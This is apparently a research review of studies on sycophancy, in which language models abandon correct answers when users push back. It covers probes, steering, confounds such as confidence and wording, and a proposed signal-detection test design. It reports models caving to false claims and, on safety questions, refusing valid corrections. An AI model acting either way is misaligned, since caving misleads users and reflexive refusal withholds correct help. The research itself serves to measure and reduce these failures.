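*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) compared three scientific subjects. Safety tuning seems most likely to help with vaccine safety, because a false claim can lead someone to refuse a vaccine. Cheon collected 135,000 single replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some prompts asked about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

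The main scale measures wording. Cheon counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus, normalised the count to a rate, and subtracted the rate for a neutral user from the rate for a strongly sceptical one. A positive number means the model asserted the consensus more when the user doubted it. Across both kinds of climate prompt, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 for the neutral user to 0.185 for the sceptical one, a change of +0.119.

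| Model and kind of prompt | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, myths | +0.133 | −0.050 |
| Llama, facts | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Qwen, facts | +0.065 | +0.061 |

Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly when the user was sceptical, but rebutted vaccine myths less strongly. On evolution, it hardly reacted to the user's scepticism about facts. We would expect the opposite if safety tuning made the model firmest where false beliefs do the most harm.

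Several controls make a simple artefact less likely:

- Each prompt came in five wordings, so the result does not depend on one phrase.
- Users who expressed concern instead of scepticism barely changed the replies, so the models were not just reacting to an engaged user.
- A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's replies and found the one to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.
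- The rate for neutral users was almost unrelated to the later change (*r* = 0.10), so the models had not simply run out of room to become more assertive.
- Qwen reacted about equally to scepticism about climate and vaccine facts, so vaccines are not inherently harder to measure.

The judge's comparison supports the increase in assertiveness, but the evidence for the fall on vaccine myths comes from counting phrases. A model might mention consensus less to a hesitant parent and explain the evidence more gently, while still correcting the myth. These measures also don't show how often models flip. Another automated judge scored replies for false balance from 0 to 3 and found almost none at any level of scepticism, so the models rarely presented the myth as a credible alternative.

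Cheon then used probes to investigate why some models stayed steady. In Llama and Qwen, a probe could perfectly separate activations for neutral users from those for strongly sceptical ones. In Mistral, whose wording hardly changed, the best probe was right only 72% of the time. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed firm because it largely didn't detect the scepticism. After five increasingly sceptical turns, however, it became more assertive about climate.

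This would be a third kind of firmness, different from honesty and refusal, but the probe evidence for it is thin. The published confidence intervals are consistent with a test on only about 50 examples, and a perfect score might mean only that the probe detected the extra sceptical words. Cheon also replaced Llama's activations for sceptical users with those for neutral users, but the results were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

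### A direction for caving that disappeared on new questions

With thousands of numbers per example and few examples, a probe can find a direction that separates almost any two groups, including groups chosen at random. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows how easily this can produce a false discovery.

Researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways. Qwen replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones, and Llama replaced 43.1%. The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations just before the second reply that predicted whether the model was about to cave. They compared cases of caving and holding firm on the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which questions were hard.

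In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.81 when the researchers tested it on the same conversations they had trained it on. When they held out whole questions from training and tested it on those, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

With more data, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, both below the 0.70 minimum that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance for a usable direction. They also shuffled the labels to estimate how well the method would score by chance. Qwen's score was barely above the resulting threshold of 0.574, and Llama's was below its threshold of 0.581. The same method scored 1.000 at detecting whether the user had challenged the model at all, so it could find a strong direction when there was one.

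Because both models failed the test, the researchers did not try steering. Their result doesn't rule out an internal signal for caving, which might be found in larger models, in particular attention heads or in the reply itself. They point to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which reports that probes detected sycophancy in many parts of a model, but steering was effective only through a small number of heads.

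Probes that read the reply do better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on replies to users who suggested wrong answers. The probe was about 99% accurate on reworded prompts, including those from a new dataset. When users applied a very different kind of influence, its accuracy at the original threshold fell to chance, although it still ranked replies fairly well. As in the training experiments, changing what the user does seems to matter more than changing the questions.

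Steering can also affect caving in some models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested three directions for caving on MMLU questions against a random direction. The most effective direction came from replies to which the researchers had added an explicit apology or disagreement. This direction might partly control whether the model sounds apologetic, and it may not be why the model caves without steering.

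Steering that reduces sycophancy can also make a model agree less with users who are right. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with users who stated true facts, such as the shape of the Earth, by 3.4 points with casual prompts and 30.0 points with neutral ones. But in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering Qwen3-30B along a direction for sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement almost unchanged.

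### Medical questions and ordinary facts

Few experiments compare a model's internal activity on medical questions with its activity on other subjects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) did so for failures that involve no user pressure. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave a wrong answer after long reasoning about a medical question that it usually got right. A probe trained to recognise these failures in medicine was 61.4% accurate on science and mathematics questions, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the science and mathematics questions reached 70.0%. Medicine therefore seems to share part of the signal with those subjects. But none of the 29 ways Liu tried of steering the model reliably corrected its medical answers, and four attempts on science and mathematics also failed.

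Even a large difference between a medical probe and a trivia probe might come from the datasets. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained truth probes on medical exam questions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on new medical specialties, by about 0.10 when the questions were rewritten as a patient or a doctor might phrase them, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other medical exams. Differences in question format did not explain why changing the exam lowered AUROC more than changing the specialty.

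Researchers would need to match medical and ordinary questions for source and wording, then apply the same pressure to both while recording activations. None of these experiments did that. They also used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, many of them from 2024, because outside researchers can't normally read the activations of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. These assistants may represent truth and pressure differently from the models tested.

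## How to test whether firmness is honesty or topic-specific refusal

Researchers can still compare how the leading assistants respond to users who dispute medical facts and to users who dispute other facts. They can learn about safety tuning from this comparison only if the two sets of questions match on everything else that affects whether a model caves. Several recent experiments show that there are many such factors.

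### Confidence, difficulty and luck

Models give up right answers far more often in subjects where they are less accurate. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models unanimously favoured a wrong answer. Across the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, the share of right answers they gave up fell as their accuracy in the subject rose (*r* = −0.92). Differences in accuracy therefore account for about 85% of the variation between subjects, so little of it on exam questions is left to attribute to safety tuning. The pressure came from supposed other models, though, and the figure could be different when it comes from a user.

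Luck exaggerates the effect of difficulty. A model that guesses at random among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, its lucky guesses will equal about a third of its wrong answers. With an accuracy of *a*, they make up this share of its right answers:

(1 − *a*) / (3*a*)

If a model scores 80% in one subject and 40% in another, about 8% of its right answers in the first are lucky guesses, compared with half in the second. The model has no knowledge to support a lucky guess, so it would seem to cave more in the harder subject even if it held equally firm on the answers it knew in both.

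Hussain and Nielbo tried to remove guesses by keeping only answers that a model had defended against a single wrong peer. When a unanimous group then disagreed, the models gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU, compared with 22.8% of all their right answers. But this filter also removes answers that a model knew and gave up easily, so the true rate for known answers is probably between the two.

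Asking a question many times before applying any pressure avoids that problem. Guo and colleagues did this, and even among questions that a model had answered the same way every time, it switched more often in medicine than in economics. Among these questions, the models also switched less often in business (16.2%) than in medical treatment (24.5%), although they were less certain about business than about medicine. If confidence explained everything, they would have switched more often in business. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model, fits this pattern less well, since it switched on 13.9% of these questions in business and 9.8% in treatment.

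Whether a model caves also depends on which wrong answer the user suggests. Guo and colleagues found that models switched more often when the suggestion was the wrong option they already ranked as most plausible, even if they had answered consistently beforehand. In medicine, a wrong diagnosis is often similar to the right one, so a model may be more likely to switch to it than to a wrong answer in economics. A fair test should therefore use suggested answers that are equally plausible to the model across domains, as well as questions on which it is equally confident in its own answer.

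Matching for confidence would still leave some caving unexplained. Lee found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least 90% probability, after the user merely said "I don't think that's right" and asked if it was sure.

### Close calls and the no-pressure control

Models sometimes change an answer when nobody has objected to it. Huang and Zhang measured this with SycoLens, which replays a conversation containing a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The control replay deletes only the user's line, so the effect of that line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control, and an ordinary flip rate would count all of those changes as responses to the user.

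Pressure has its greatest effect on questions where the model could easily have gone either way. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge 240 short moral stories, 21 times each, and measured how close each judgement was to an even split:

*u* = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the share of the 21 replies that gave one of the two verdicts. The value of *u* is 0 when the replies are unanimous and approaches 1 when they split evenly. A user who stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence moved the models about 40 percentage points more on close calls (*u* of at least 0.35) than on unanimous ones. If 30% of the geography questions in a test are close calls but only 10% of the medical ones are, that difference alone would create a gap of about 8 points between the two domains.

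Removing the close calls would not remove the effect of pressure, however. For the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories on which they had been unanimous, because there were so many such stories. The stories have no answer key, so these figures measure changes of verdict rather than caving.

### What the user says, and where

Two tests can measure different weaknesses if only one has the user name an alternative answer. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when a user mildly disputed the verdict without giving another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 points for the mild dispute. If a medical test uses the first kind of message and a trivia test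 uses the second, GPT-5-mini will look weaker in medicine and Haiku will look weaker in trivia.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a problem of this kind in SycEval, Fanous and colleagues' comparison of mathematics and medical advice. SycEval had users object either before or after the model answered, and attributed the difference in results to timing. But at its two weakest levels of pressure, only the objections made before the model answered named an answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the user objects after the model answers and names a different answer.

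Naming an answer increased the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points across five combinations of model and question format. At SycEval's weakest level of pressure, the increase reached 49.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. When both versions named an answer, models gave in less to objections made in advance in three of the five combinations, the opposite of SycEval's result. All the models were small and open, so the effect may be smaller in commercial ones, but 14 points would still exceed many of the domain gaps researchers have reported.

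Even an instruction about the format of the reply can affect how often a model caves. SycEval's objections end by asking for the correct answer in a concise response. When Gupta and colleagues moved that request to the original question, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of changing right answers to wrong ones fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its rate of correcting wrong answers barely changed. The change had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.

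Lee's limits on reply length mainly affected corrections. Raising the limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens increased the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%, while the share of right answers it lost rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. If warnings take up more of a model's medical replies than of its other replies, a tight limit will cut off its reasoning more often in medicine.

Yes-or-no questions need extra care because pressure can make models more likely to answer "no", regardless of what "no" means in context. Huang and Zhang found this by asking about the same verdict in two ways, for example whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. If the right answer is usually "yes" in one domain and "no" in the other, this bias will create a gap between the domains. Asking every question both ways and averaging the results removes most of it.

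### Tests that reward refusing to listen

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model changing its view under pressure and changing it because of new evidence, which many benchmarks count together. In one of its examples, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the team lead merely insists, but it should change its view if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

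A metric that counts only changes of position scores a model better for ignoring valid new evidence than for updating on it. Pulipaka and colleagues used the method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, to score 55 conversations in which the user supplied such evidence. The method recorded a flip in 25 of them, and 14 of those flips were appropriate updates.

Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. After the strongest challenge, an automated grader flagged 40 replies as sycophantic. Their own judge rated 20 of these not sycophantic, so they read all 20. In nine, the model had rightly corrected a mistake, and in the other 11 it had kept a right answer that the grader misread. A different grader flagged 93 of the same replies. A comparison between domains could therefore be wrong because the grader is more accurate on mathematics than on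 medical prose.

Current models can update well when the evidence is plain. Across 16 runs with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the judge found no failures to update on valid evidence. Models seem to update less readily when the support is weaker. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers that users suggested and 27% of those attributed to a reliable source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The suggested answer was right for half of the questions. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also gave little weight to a source it had reason to trust.

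### Measuring judgement separately from reluctance

A model can keep most of its right answers when users challenge them either because it recognises bad corrections or because it rarely changes any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It describes an observer who responds whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Here the observer is the model, the evidence is whatever makes the user's answer seem right, and responding means adopting that answer. This counts as a hit if the user's answer is right and a false alarm if it is wrong.

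The theory then gives two measures. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the average strength of the evidence for right and for wrong suggestions, in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −(*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)) / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A *d*′ of zero means the model adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often. A positive *c* means the model is reluctant to change its answer, and a negative *c* means it changes readily.

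A single accuracy score can hide differences in how models behave. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models could tell when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time. The two were about equally good at distinguishing when the tool was needed and differed mainly in their thresholds for calling it.

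DuET-PD, the experiment in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, provides both rates needed for this analysis. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 85.32% of corrections and gave up 51.08% of its right answers:

- *d*′ = 1.05 − 0.03 = 1.02
- *c* = −(1.05 + 0.03) / 2 = −0.54

On safety questions, it accepted 26.33% of corrections and gave up 12.47% of its right answers:

- *d*′ = −0.63 − (−1.15) = 0.52
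- *c* = −(−0.63 − 1.15) / 2 = 0.89

On these figures, GPT-4o was much more reluctant to change its answers on safety questions, but it was no better, and if anything worse, at telling good corrections from bad ones. The same calculation gives these values for all nine models.

| Model | *d*′, knowledge | *d*′, safety | *c*, knowledge | *c*, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.89 |
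| GPT-4o-mini | 1.24 | 1.05 | −1.18 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.91 | −1.37 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.45 | −1.90 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −1.00 | −2.03 | −1.07 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.55 | −0.47 | −0.90 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.64 | −0.48 | −1.28 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.57 | −0.30 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | −0.27 | −1.62 | −0.54 |

Every model was more reluctant to change its answer on safety questions, and only Gemma-2-9B showed better judgement there. Llama-3-8B accepted corrections more often than it caved, by 3 percentage points on knowledge questions and 10 on safety questions. Subtracting the rates this way can mislead, because it makes the model's judgement look three times as good on safety when *d*′ is almost the same in both domains. Both knowledge rates are above 95%, where a small difference in percentage points can represent a large difference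 in evidence.

In that experiment, resist-only training hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's *d*′ on knowledge questions (0.41 to 0.44), but its *c* went from −2.03 to 1.29. Balanced training raised *d*′ from −1.00 to 1.62 on safety questions, but only from 0.41 to 0.62 on knowledge questions.

Other ways of making models firmer often seem to act mainly on the threshold. Hussain and Nielbo tested six, and five made models more resistant to wrong peers only by making them less open to right ones. With the best published method, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. The sixth method, having the model reason through the question before answering, improved resistance by 7.2 points and openness by 9.6 in MMLU subjects where models could usually work out the answer themselves. On very hard science questions and obscure facts, reasoning had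 the same trade-off as the other methods.

### Why these values need care

The hits and false alarms in DuET-PD come from different questions, because users suggested right answers only where the model had been wrong. GPT-4o's hits on safety therefore come from about 70 questions, some of which may have debatable answer keys. If GPT-4o was justified in disagreeing with the key on a third of the 70 and never gave way on them, its *d*′ on the rest would be about 0.9 instead of 0.52. Even if the key is entirely correct, the sample is so small that the true *d*′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

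The knowledge and safety questions also come from different benchmarks. Dong and colleagues warn that values of *c* calculated from right-or-wrong labels aren't comparable between benchmarks, because they depend on the mix of examples in each. If the suggestions on safety questions were less convincing overall, whether right or wrong, GPT-4o would have adopted fewer of them and its *c* would have gone up, even with exactly the same threshold. The table is therefore good evidence that models changed their answers less on safety questions, but weaker evidence that they applied a stricter standard.

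Measuring both rates on the same questions solves the first problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) pairs each of 500 mathematics problems with a wrong hint and a valid one. When GPT-5.1 used common self-correction methods, it followed roughly 7% to 9% of the wrong hints and all of the valid ones. With a stricter method, it followed none of the wrong hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones.

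Huang and Zhang make a similar comparison using arithmetic problems that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. They replay the model's own right and wrong answers, then have the user assert the opposite. When the user sounded fairly confident, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, mostly after redoing the calculation in its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and when Haiku showed no working, it gave in 98% of the time. An ordinary flip rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's mistakes the same way.

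### A fair comparison, step by step

The researchers ask each model every candidate question 100 times without pressure. For each model, they then pair medical and non-medical questions on which it is similarly accurate, similarly consistent and similarly likely to pick the wrong answer the user will suggest. They should repeat the measurement on the chosen pairs, because 100 replies give only a noisy estimate and some pairs will have matched by chance.

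Medical questions are dangerous more often than trivia questions, so comparing the two domains can't separate the effect of domain from the effect of danger. The test needs both dangerous and harmless questions in each domain.

| | Dangerous to get wrong | Harmless to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Can a man take sildenafil with nitroglycerin? | Which organ makes insulin? |
| Non-medical | Does water put out burning cooking oil? | What is the capital of Australia? |

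Pulipaka and colleagues come closest to this test, with scenarios that cross six domains with three levels of severity. Models failed most often in conversations about family and friends and least often in science and technology. Severity made little difference, which is some evidence that danger doesn't make models firmer. But users were also more persistent in the more severe scenarios, so the danger could have made models firmer while the extra pressure made them cave, hiding both effects. The study also groups health with finance and law, so its domain results don't show how models behave on health alone.

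**The wording should be identical across domains.** Every user should make the same kind of claim with the same credentials, and should name an answer either in all conversations or in none. The format instruction should always appear in the same place, and the reply limit should be high enough for the model to finish. Using several wordings in every domain is safer than relying on one, because a single sentence might happen to suit one subject better.

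**The test should include users who are right.** Each question should appear in two conversations, one where the model starts with the right answer and the user suggests a wrong one, and one where the roles are reversed. For questions the model sometimes gets wrong, the 100 replies will already include both right and wrong starting answers. For the rest, the researchers can plant a wrong one.

However, if a test starts from an answer that the model rarely gives, the model may seem open to correction when it is only returning to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang found that most models readily dropped a verdict that went against their usual one, almost whatever the user said. Adding conversations in which the user objects without naming an answer would show how much the user's suggestion contributes.

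About half of the conversations that start from a wrong answer should start from one that is too cautious, such as a warning never to take paracetamol with ibuprofen. The non-medical version might start with the model saying that nobody should dilute bleach with water, though diluting it is standard practice. A habit of refusal should make the model hold firm on overly cautious answers like these, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on answers that are too permissive.

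In the test, some users should only assert their answer, and others should add a reason that the model can check from its own knowledge. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that researchers should judge an update by the support available at the time, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true. By that standard, a model does something wrong if it ignores a good reason, but not necessarily if it keeps a wrong answer when a user merely insists.

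**Subtract the changes that happen without pressure.** Every conversation needs a control that deletes the user's objection. The domain gap net of control is:

gap = (*M*ₚ − *M*₀) − (*N*ₚ − *N*₀)

*M* is the flip rate for medical questions and *N* is the rate for non-medical ones. The subscript p marks conversations with pressure, and 0 marks the controls. A negative gap for initially right answers means the model is firmer in medicine. The researchers calculate the gap separately for initially wrong answers.

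**Allow for differences between questions.** As Ping and colleagues found within medicine, some questions are much easier to argue a model out of than others, so a few fragile ones can look like a weakness of a whole domain. A mixed model like theirs, with random effects, gives each question its own adjustment:

*z*(probability of adopting the user's answer) = −*c* + *d*′*t* + question

Here *t* is ½ when the user is right and −½ when the user is wrong. The researchers estimate *c* and *d*′ separately for each of the four kinds of question. If they test several language models, they also include an adjustment for each model.

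The test needs more questions than most experiments have used. Distinguishing a caving rate of 10% from one of 20%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, takes about 200 questions of each kind. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes nearly 700. DuET-PD had about 50 questions per knowledge subject, and PARROT usually had about 100. Adding new questions would help more than repeating the same ones.

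Leading models may also cave too rarely for any gap to be visible. Yang and colleagues, for example, found caving in 1.3% of conversations. In that case, the researchers could use harder questions or more rounds of pressure. A simulated user who adapts to each reply would make models cave more often, but would also argue differently in different domains, so a long fixed script is better.

### What each explanation predicts

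Suppose researchers run this test on one model and get the results below. The numbers are invented, and those in brackets are from the controls.

| Questions | Right answers lost | Net of control | Wrong answers corrected | Net of control | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical | 8% (2%) | 6 points | 49% (4%) | 45 points | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Harmless medical | 24% (4%) | 20 points | 75% (8%) | 67 points | 1.38 | 0.02 |
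| Dangerous non-medical | 12% (6%) | 6 points | 58% (13%) | 45 points | 1.38 | 0.49 |
| Harmless non-medical | 29% (9%) | 20 points | 80% (13%) | 67 points | 1.40 | −0.14 |

The model lost 8% of its right answers on dangerous medical questions and 29% on harmless trivia, a gap of (8 − 2) − (29 − 9) = −14 points net of control. Danger accounts for the whole gap, since the difference between medicine and other subjects is (24 − 4) − (29 − 9) = 0 among harmless questions and (8 − 2) − (12 − 6) = 0 among dangerous ones. Someone who compared only dangerous medical questions with harmless trivia, as many people do informally, could wrongly conclude that the model is more honest about medicine. The model is also less willing to accept corrections on dangerous questions, and its *d*′ is no higher there. Topic-specific refusal predicts this pattern if the habit responds to danger.

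Other explanations would produce different tables.

| Explanation | Discrimination (*d*′) | Reluctance (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| General honesty | Similar in all four rows after matching, and higher in all of them when users give checkable reasons | Similar in all four rows |
| Refusal in response to danger | No higher in the dangerous rows | Higher in both dangerous rows, mainly where the model's first answer was too cautious |
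| Refusal in response to medical wording | No higher in the medical rows | Higher in both medical rows, including the harmless one |
| Lower confidence | Changes little when users add reasons | Lower in the less certain domain before matching, similar afterwards |
| Test artefacts | Any difference follows the wording or format if the researchers swap these between domains | The same |

Confidence and refusal are easy to mistake for each other because both make a model less likely to accept any correction, good or bad. Signal detection can separate them only if the dangerous questions are matched with other questions on which the model is equally confident. If the criterion *c* is still higher on the dangerous questions, confidence is unlikely to be the reason.

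Once the questions match, general honesty and confidence both predict four similar rows. We can distinguish them by giving the model reasons it can check. An honest model should accept good reasons and reject bad ones, which increases *d*′. A model that simply gives way whenever the user's pressure outweighs its confidence in its answer will change its answer more often when given any reason, whether or not the user is right, which lowers *c*.

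Real results will probably be mixed. A model could habitually refuse only in dangerous medical conversations, which would raise *c* in only one of the four rows. It could also have both this habit and good judgement, which the test can detect because it estimates the two separately.

### Repeating the test after training

The test on its own describes how a model behaves, but not how it came to behave that way. To find out, the researchers can train copies of one model on different data and give each copy the same test:

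- One copy learns only to resist users who make dangerous medical claims.
- One copy learns from medical conversations in which users are right half of the time.
- One copy learns from an equal number of non-medical conversations, also with users who are right half of the time.
- One copy trains on ordinary conversations without any disagreement, in case extra training alone changes the results.

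If firmness is general, the balanced medical training should increase *d*′ on non-medical questions, and the balanced non-medical training should increase it on medical ones. If models learn firmness topic by topic, *d*′ should rise only in the domain of the training. The copy trained only to resist shows how far a habit of refusal spreads. Its *c* might rise only on dangerous medical questions, on everything dangerous, on everything medical, or everywhere. Refusal spread widely in Chen and colleagues' experiment with drug names, where the training data included no ordinary requests to limit it.

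The training conversations should also differ from the test conversations in wording and in the kind of pressure the user applies. Otherwise, a copy of the model could improve on non-medical questions only because it has learned to recognise one sentence.

Training can also fail to separate the two quantities. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to unsupported pressure and updating on evidence depend on overlapping parts of the network, though the amount of overlap varies between models and tasks. If the balanced training does not raise *d*′, this may be because the model is too small or the method too crude, not because general honesty is impossible. Repeating the training on models of several sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

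Removing safety tuning would test the original explanation most directly. Zahraei and colleagues have post-trained Llama-3.1-8B on public data with and without its safety examples, but they used the two versions to study document summaries. Applying the four-way test to such a pair would show whether safety tuning makes a model hold firm when users argue. If safety tuning only teaches a habit of refusal, the version without safety examples should have a lower *c* on dangerous questions and the same *d*′. If it also teaches the model to recognise dangerous falsehoods, *d*′ on those questions should be lower too.
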